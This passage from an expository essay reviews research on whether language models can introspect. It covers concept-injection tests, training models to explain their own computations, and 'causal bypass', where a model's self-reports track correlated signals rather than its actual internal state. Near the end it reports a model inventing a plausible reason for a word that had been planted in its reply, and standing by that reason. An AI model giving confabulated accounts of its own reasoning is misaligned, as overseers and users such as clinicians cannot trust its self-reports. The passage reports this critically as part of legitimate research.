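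The comparison with random vectors is less decisive than it looks, because Zou and colleagues chose the 300 concepts that their models located best, and a layer and strength that suited concept vectors, but did not select the random vectors. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, got a different result when they altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B, using concept vectors in half of the trials and random vectors in the other half. The model found the altered sentence 89.6% of the time. Even if it found every sentence altered with a concept vector, it must have found at least 79% of those altered with a random one. Some models therefore respond to meaningless disturbances under some conditions.

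Swapping one word in a list is much milder than telling a model it is obsessed, so the study does not fully resolve the question raised by the experiment with strange prompts. Zou and colleagues regard detecting an anomaly as a possible first stage of introspection, and argue that the gate heads rule out a direct link from disturbance to answer. The gate heads are evidence of an intermediate step, but not of second-order monitoring. A burglar alarm can have one circuit that controls whether it rings and another that shows which room was entered, without representing its own workings.

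### A shared source for choices and reports

Another objection is that models that accurately report planted preferences may have learned the choices and the reports separately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a common source. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices made from planted preference weights, but not on reports. At an early checkpoint, the weights behind the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the planted ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

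Between the two checkpoints, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this made it available to the model's existing machinery for verbal reports. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers also made reports more accurate.

They then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a different new character, with one model starting from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other.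 The accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

So a model that reports its choices accurately need not have learned to do so separately from learning to make them. But both the reports and the choices may still come from a stored preference, which the model could use without observing itself choose. The two groups' scores also overlap, so a score can't establish which group an individual model belongs to. And since all the models that reported accurately started from the later checkpoint, the extra training may explain part of the difference.

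### Training models to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models directly on the results of interpretability experiments. The models learned to describe what activates a given feature, to predict how an output changes when researchers replace an activation (known as patching), and to predict whether an answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. The table gives the share of exactly correct explanations of Qwen3-8B on the last two tasks:

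| Explainer | Effects of patching | Effects of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Models generally explained themselves better than other models did, as they had by a small margin in the prediction test. When describing Llama 3.1 8B's features, the model itself scored 76.2 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the far larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74.1. But two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.0 and 77.1, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Singh and colleagues see this as a consequence of architecture, because a model already works in the format of its own activations, while a different model must learn to translate them.

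The tasks also differ from introspection. In the feature and patching tasks, Li and colleagues fed the relevant vector to the explainer as an extra token, so it didn't have to find anything in its own processing. In the hint task, a model could work out how it would answer without the hint and compare that answer with the hinted option, without knowing how the hint had affected it.

These results don't show that a clinician can trust an explanation obtained simply by asking a model. Without training to explain itself, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although Li and colleagues had chosen the cases so that it did in about half. They also trained a copy of the model to explain the unchanged original, so the explainer was not quite the same model as the one it explained. They warn that users must check such self-descriptions with more rigorous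 methods when the stakes are high.

Even very accurate reports may not depend on the state they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron at a particular token. On ordinary text, the reports closely matched the true values. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often did not match the new one. They were no better than chance for neurons in late layers at tokens well before the question. The models had evidently learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

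Including overwritten values in the training fixed most of the problem, but the ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training. A model that had learned to report how heavily it weighs blood pressure could fail in the same way, since its reports might be right for ordinary patients but wrong when something unusual changed the weighting.

### From an injected concept to a decision

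Injected concepts are unusually easy to report. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the added vector was three to six times as large as the activations it altered, and nothing in the conversation explained it. But a model can weigh the 60-year-old man's blood pressure against his age without anything unusual happening, and a mechanism that detects anomalies would not pick that up.

Rubin and colleagues measured how easy an injection is to find. In an untrained OLMo with random weights, a simple probe of the activations picked out the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Early in training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still at chance. The model later learned to report the location, but it may not need wider access to the network's computation to do this, because the location is so easy to read from the activations.

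An explanation must also connect a state to its effect. "I detect the concept of dust" only describes a state, while "I said high risk because of his blood pressure" is a claim about what produced an answer. Researchers could test whether that claim comes from access to the process by changing how strongly the network weighs blood pressure, leaving the record the same, and checking whether the explanation changes along with the judgement. Tang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for single activations, but not for the reasons behind a decision.

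Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how much the two abilities can differ. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model normally said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before that reply, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect, so the answer depended on the model's earlier activations. But the model also made up a reason for thinking of the word. Its reason for "bread" was so bizarre that it withdrew its claim. In another case, it invented a plausible reason and stood by it.
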